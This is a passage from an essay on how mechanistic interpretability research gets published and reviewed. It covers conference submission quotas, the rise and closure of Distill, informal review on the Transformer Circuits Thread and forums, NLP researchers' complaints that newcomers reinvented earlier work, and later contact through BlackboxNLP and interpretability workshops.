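At 500 submissions every 60 days, the journal would get about 3,040 a year, which is within that capacity. At 500 every 19 days, it would get about 9,600. Editors reject some papers without review and can recruit more reviewers, but they would need to more than double the pool to keep up. Robertson found stable waiting times from 2023 onwards, but nearly all of those papers were submitted before the surge.

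TMLR responded with annual quotas. Someone who writes alone may submit two papers a year, and someone whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. Reviewers and editors may submit twice as many. A lone researcher could not publish one circuit a month there.

The conferences have also made it harder for newcomers to get a review. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which took effect with the October cycle, requires each submission to come with a qualified person who will review or chair. Submissions without one enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity, and the organisers may reject the rest unread. Resubmissions need a reviewer too. ICLR now lets each author submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review.

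The organisers had reason to act. In May 2026, 38% of submissions to ACL Rolling Review came from authors for whom it could find no publication record. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The chairs rejected a quarter of these without sending them for review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. However, some of the submissions without a qualified reviewer were excellent.

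These rules burden people who enter mechanistic interpretability from outside academia. Someone with a dozen good forum posts and no conference papers usually does not qualify as a reviewer. ACL Rolling Review lets such authors nominate a qualified outsider who vouches for the paper, and it has begun to broaden its criteria. An author with academic friends can therefore get in more easily than one without, and anyone who loses the lottery must wait for another cycle. For them, the surge has slowed the process even though the official calendar has not changed.

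Workshops offer less relief from the constraints of conference review than they used to. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which moves between the large machine learning conferences, received 143 submissions in 2024 and 801 in 2026. The organisers had room for only about 200 posters and accepted other good papers as virtual papers.

In the 2027 call for papers, ICLR's organisers also tell experienced authors that AI tools may let them finish their old kind of project in half the time, and that "what we want most is your slow science". This suits a long report better than a short note on one circuit, although the nine-page limit remains. Many reviewers are turning to AI for help, and Jessica warns that automated checks could change what people study. If passing tests for replication or statistical significance helps a paper, authors will put more effort into passing them and less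 into theory and exploratory work.

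## What publishing without conference review gained and cost

Long before the surge of 2026, some critics had stopped waiting for conferences to change. Olah helped found a journal with its own form of review. When it closed, he and his colleagues published their work themselves and asked people they knew to check it.

### A journal for explanations

Olah and Shan Carter, who both worked at Google, launched Distill on 20 March 2017 with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and others. In their announcement, *Distill*, Carter and Olah (2017) complained that machine learning had plenty of conferences and journals but none dedicated to explanations and interactive diagrams, so such work didn't count as a "real academic contribution", however useful it was. According to the journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, people who built a good diagram often had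 to write a "proxy paper" about it to get any credit, which meant doing the work twice. According to the page, conference deadlines also caused unclear writing.

The first articles explained known methods. One let readers feed handwriting to a recurrent network and watch its activations change. Y Combinator's *Distill*, published at the launch, described the founders' plan to publish original research too.

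Distill's editors reviewed articles on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code. The reviews became public when an article came out, and readers could keep suggesting corrections. The editors' account of the first year, Distill (2018), reports 12 papers, more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. Some articles came with code that ran in a web browser, and over 6,000 readers opened it. The editors calculated that the citation average would put Distill in the top 2% of journals, but admitted that the comparison favored a journal with so few papers.

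According to the same account, one early problem was that few researchers could design the kind of article Distill wanted. The editors taught them, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors were all volunteers with other jobs, and some authors faced a "slow and indecisive review process". The editors also feared that their high standards encouraged people to hold back early results. They hoped to publish more short articles on narrow topics, as they later did with the Circuits thread.

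Distill also had to follow some of the customs it was meant to help researchers escape. To count as a real academic publication, it could not accept articles that had already been formally published in much the same form, and it was wary of those that had been published informally.

### Why the editors stopped

Distill stopped taking new articles on 2 July 2021, at first for a year and then indefinitely. Olah, Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the explanation, Distill (2021). The editors had expected universities and employers to take unusual work seriously if it appeared in a journal, but after four years they no longer believed this. They thought that more liberal institutions would value a good article wherever it appeared, and that more conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. The main obstacles for authors were the enormous effort the articles took and the need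 for both scientific and design skills, which few people had, rather than a lack of venues.

This was the editors' impression, without figures on hiring or promotion. But it deserves some weight, because founders have little reason to exaggerate the failure of their own plan. It suggests that the problem Olah described to Hubinger in 2019 was harder to solve than he had hoped, because a new outlet does not change what a hiring committee values.

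Distill's editors also found that running a journal made it harder to help authors. An editor who had spent 50 hours improving an article then had to decide impartially whether to accept it. That much work might deserve co-authorship, but an editor could hardly judge a paper as one of its authors. Editors wrote a good share of Distill's articles, which some critics saw as a kind of corruption. Distill turned down several articles by editors that it considered valuable, to avoid the appearance of corruption. Several volunteers burned out, and review slowed until it was much like review at any other journal.

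For most papers, the editors now recommended self-publication and informal review, in which authors ask colleagues for comments. They said informal review was often smoother and faster than formal review, and gave more constructive and relevant feedback. Authors have the most to gain from a quick review, but at a journal they have little control over its speed, and the overworked reviewers and editors are in no hurry. A colleague who agrees to read a draft is trying to help someone they know and doesn't have to decide whether the paper should be published.

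The essay acknowledges that formal review can filter out bad papers, give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere, and push groups at different institutions to address each other's criticism. Hiding names may also make review more equitable. The editors doubted that journals were the best way to achieve this, and suggested concentrating review on important and controversial papers. In their experience, reviewers worked far harder when they thought a review mattered.

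Distill's closure is weak evidence against peer review in general, because its editors spent so much of their time teaching people to make diagrams. TMLR, which opened eight months later, does not offer that help. Informal review works best for people with well-informed friends. Olah could get comments from several leading laboratories, which would not be possible for a student with no contacts in the field.

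### Colleagues as reviewers

Five months after Distill closed, the Transformer Circuits Thread began on its own website. Its monthly updates published the kind of result that usually stays inside a laboratory. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers asked readers to treat an update like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. Some of the results were minor points that the researchers would probably never write a paper about.

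That month Jack Lindsey reported a small experiment on whether a model uses the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Lindsey switched features off or doubled their strength, and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from other changes of similar size. The features had more influence than one would expect by chance. In the same update, Olah and three colleagues proposed a new kind of autoencoder that would also account for how features affect the output. In a brief trial, its features were about as good as the usual ones. The team did not expect to return to the idea for several months and invited others to try it. A conference would probably have rejected both items as unfinished, but other researchers could use them at once.

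The practice has continued. For example, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) published *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an "informal note" on a problem they had come to see as central to explaining whole models instead of single examples.

The thread also experimented with review. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues wrote a paper on superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. They studied it in tiny networks trained on artificial data. They invited comments from outside researchers with whom they had discussed early results, and printed the comments and their own replies with the paper.

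Several commenters had rerun the experiments. Two OpenAI researchers reproduced some of the main plots "with very little fuss". A researcher at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, reproduced many more and added that the results looked quite different if the neurons used another formula to turn their inputs into activations. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the simplest case exactly and found a type of solution that the paper had not described. Fred Zhang, a PhD student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, gave a mathematical reason for a regularity the researchers had only observed. Nanda later added a comment on the linear board representation in Othello-GPT. Olah had suggested that this representation might exist before Nanda published the result.

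Conference reviewers seldom rerun a paper's experiments, so in this respect the paper received a stricter check than most accepted papers do. But its networks were small enough for anyone to train. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same way, because the company has not released the model's weights.

Forum comments can serve a similar purpose to conference review. After the superposition paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether a sparse autoencoder could recover features from artificial data whose true features they knew. It recovered them almost perfectly. When they posted a report on a forum, readers questioned the assumptions behind the data and pointed out that the test was easier because it had relatively few features to separate. Sharkey replied that the comments had made him "a bit less confident" in that way of generating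 data. He and others later wrote a paper about sparse autoencoders in language models, which ICLR accepted for 2024. The researchers benefited from both the forum discussion and the later conference review.

Researchers at different laboratories also kept each other informed, which was a good substitute for a conference for anyone inside their circle. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) summarises discussions among people from Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, and some independent researchers. Olah, Nanda and others commented on the draft.

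### The charge of reinvention

From 2023, NLP researchers outside the circle complained on social media that the newcomers did not know the literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected some of these posts. Jacob Andreas was "excited" to see that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon wrote that a contingent of people studying language models did not engage meaningfully with ACL papers. Yoav Artzi thought that a supposedly new ability of language models resembled an example in a 2014 paper on word vectors.

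Belinkov made the most specific complaint, about a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on interpreting and controlling language models through their internal representations. Belinkov called the work important but said that it ignored a large body of research from the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines. Missing a baseline is more serious than omitting a courtesy citation, because a researcher who doesn't know about Hewitt and Liang's control task, for example, may mistake a probe's memorisation for something the model has learned.

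Nanda's 2022 guide mistakenly credited activation patching to a paper Meng and colleagues published that year, but Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used it on neural networks in 2020. A newcomer who read only the 2022 paper and its successors would miss what Vig and colleagues had found about the limits of testing neurons one at a time.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found a similar gap in the field's teaching material. Popular tutorials and guides often began their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022, after the causal studies in NLP had appeared. Even the field's own work was hard to find, with the most accessible introductions still scattered across blogs and lists when Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves published their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, in 2024.

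Many NLP researchers, in turn, had never heard of the forums. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have mistaken this silence for a lack of interest. If so, each group had an unsound reason not to approach the other.

The charge does not fit every paper. The superposition paper by Elhage and colleagues traced the idea to earlier research by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, who had suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings might be a mixture of one vector per meaning. After publication, readers pointed out more connections, and the researchers added a section on them. This happened without conference review, but only because those readers had come across the paper and written to the researchers.

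Reinvention can be useful, because a result is more credible when two groups reach it independently. But the second group could have provided the same benefit by deliberately replicating the first group's work, and it would have known which mistakes to avoid.

### Whether reviewers would have noticed

Informal review is poorly suited to catching missing references. Authors tend to ask people who have read the same things they have, and these reviewers may not know of an earlier study that the authors missed. Most people who commented on the superposition paper came from AI companies or safety organisations. They were very good at checking its experiments but less likely to know the work published at BlackboxNLP.

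A conference assigns reviewers whom the authors did not choose. Suppose that a share $q$ of its reviewers know the relevant earlier work and that each paper gets three of them at random. The chance that at least one knows it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^3$$

If one reviewer in ten knows the omitted work, the chance that at least one of three reviewers knows it is 27%. If half of them do, the chance is 87.5%. Both figures are upper limits on the chance that review catches the omission, because a reviewer who knows the work still has to notice that it is missing and mention it.

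The choice of conference therefore matters a great deal. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Reviewers at a conference like ICML would often have missed a precedent from NLP. At the other extreme, the reviewers listed in BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023) include Hewitt, Pimentel, Elazar, Ravfogel, Saphra and Wiegreffe, so a paper that reinvented the control task or amnesic probing could have gone to a reviewer who invented it.

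Saphra and Wiegreffe say that complaints about omitted NLP work continued after the newcomers began to publish at conferences, which suggests that review did not solve the problem. However, they don't list the omissions in any reviewed paper, and several of the posts they quote don't identify the paper that provoked them. It is therefore unclear how often reviewed papers on mechanistic interpretability leave out the same NLP work.

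Review has let similar faults through. Many early probing studies in NLP passed review at the field's own venues without proper baselines. Some of those baselines did not exist yet, so omitting them was a milder fault than ignoring published ones. EMNLP reviewers also missed the mistake about the 2014 NeurIPS experiment in Rogers and Augenstein's paper on peer review.

Conference review would also have missed one of the main sources of the problem, the beginner's guides and reading lists that newcomers read first, because nobody submits those to conferences. A referee who corrected the history of activation patching in one paper would not have changed the guide.

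I can't put useful numbers on this from the evidence, but it is clear enough that specialist NLP reviewers would have caught many of the omissions, general machine learning reviewers fewer, and the authors' friends fewer still.

### Safety researchers who argued for review

Some safety researchers wanted their colleagues to publish more conventionally. In 2023 David Krueger, a machine learning academic worried about extinction risk from AI, argued for this in a forum post, *Publish or perish*. Researchers outside academia had told Krueger that they could just talk to each other, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy to learn. Krueger replied that they were failing to reach people they didn't know who had valuable expertise, at a time when more machine learning researchers were becoming interested in safety. Perhaps funders should insist on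 results that outsiders could read.

Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that unpublished research has a "moat" around it: anyone who wants to work on the subject has to talk to the people already doing it, and nobody more skilled comes along to prove them wrong. Krueger did not accuse anyone of planning this. Several commenters found the idea implausible, because forum posts are free to read and anyone can follow a link. One of them thought boredom with academic formatting was a much better explanation.

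The best objection in the comments came from a researcher working on both neuroscience and AI safety, who argued that for some projects, the time needed to get into a machine learning conference would cut research and discussion by half or more. The researcher said a blog post written without insider jargon might reach as many machine learning researchers in far less time, and authors who wanted something that looked serious and was easy to cite could post a preprint. The researcher also emailed neuroscientists to ask for comments on drafts about their work, and some replied that perhaps nobody except their collaborators and referees had ever read their papers so closely.

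Another commenter answered that few people contact strangers so energetically. Publication is a public good, so someone who considers only their own interests will publish too little. It is also easy to believe you are making progress when reviewers would quickly show that your work duplicates something you have never heard of. NLP researchers made the same complaint that year.

A commenter who had shown forum articles to machine learning researchers said that some assumed an unknown author must be unknown for a reason. Others found the argument so far from code and mathematics that they could not even say it was wrong. A preprint with a clear method section would help researchers assess the argument, but it might not overcome their distrust of an unknown author.

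Posting preprints could also take work. The commenters disagreed about how readily arXiv, the field's main preprint server, accepted forum work. One said that submitting a post that already looked like a paper could take less than an hour. Another had the impression that the moderators didn't want forum posts at all. Others had got work accepted after rewriting and expanding it considerably.

A preprint and a clear post can do most of what Krueger asked for. They make a finding easy to search for and cite, and they let critics respond at once. Until mid-2023, though, mechanistic interpretability researchers seldom posted preprints, so many were skipping this easier step as well as conference review. A preprint cannot provide a reader from outside the authors' circle who has agreed to read the whole paper, but authors can find one by email, as the neuroscience commenter did. An email to Belinkov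 or Geiger before posting might have done more to fix the missing citations than three reviews from a general machine learning conference.

### Contact since 2023

By 2023 both groups were trying to engage with each other. Papers by Wang and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues appeared at ICLR. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to NLP venues, arguing that shared conferences would help the community grow even if people disagreed about methods.

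The sixth BlackboxNLP workshop, held in Singapore on 7 December 2023, listed mechanistic interpretability among its topics. It accepted 46 of 66 submissions, including 17 short abstracts. The first session of talks included the Othello-GPT paper by Andrew Lee, Wattenberg and Nanda, and the afternoon session began with a paper by Jing Huang, Geiger and colleagues on how to test written explanations of neurons. The day ended with an hour-long panel, to which the organisers had invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to discuss the divide. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded that the newcomers had tried to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at the specialised NLP venues.

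That changed slowly. In slides for a November 2024 talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe still wrote that members of the mechanistic interpretability community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach". Members of that community had set up their own workshop at ICML in Vienna that July. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Barez, Chan and colleagues, lists Nanda among the organisers, along with Mor Geva, who had co-written work presented at BlackboxNLP the year before.

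NLP researchers were more willing to join safety researchers' events than the reverse. Nanda and Geiger sat on the same panel in 2024 (NeurIPS, *Panel Discussion*), the year that Geiger and colleagues disputed the paper on patching illusions. In 2025 Geiger and Wiegreffe joined Nanda in organising the second mechanistic interpretability workshop (NeurIPS, 2025), a year after Wiegreffe had described the split between the groups. More than 600 people attended, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the proposal for a third workshop in 2026.

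These workshops kept some of the informality of the forums. In its call for papers, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) accepted both four-page and nine-page papers and asked people who had written papers in the field to review. For its 2026 meeting in Seoul, the workshop set a deadline of 8 May and promised decisions by 12 June (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*). It welcomed work at any stage, and because it does not publish formal proceedings, authors could also send the same paper to a conference.

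Reviewers drawn from the field may share its blind spots, as colleagues do, but the field now includes more people who know the NLP literature. Safety researchers' methods also now appear at NLP venues. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 lists 28 full papers, including a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, the tool that Sharkey and colleagues first tried out publicly on a forum.
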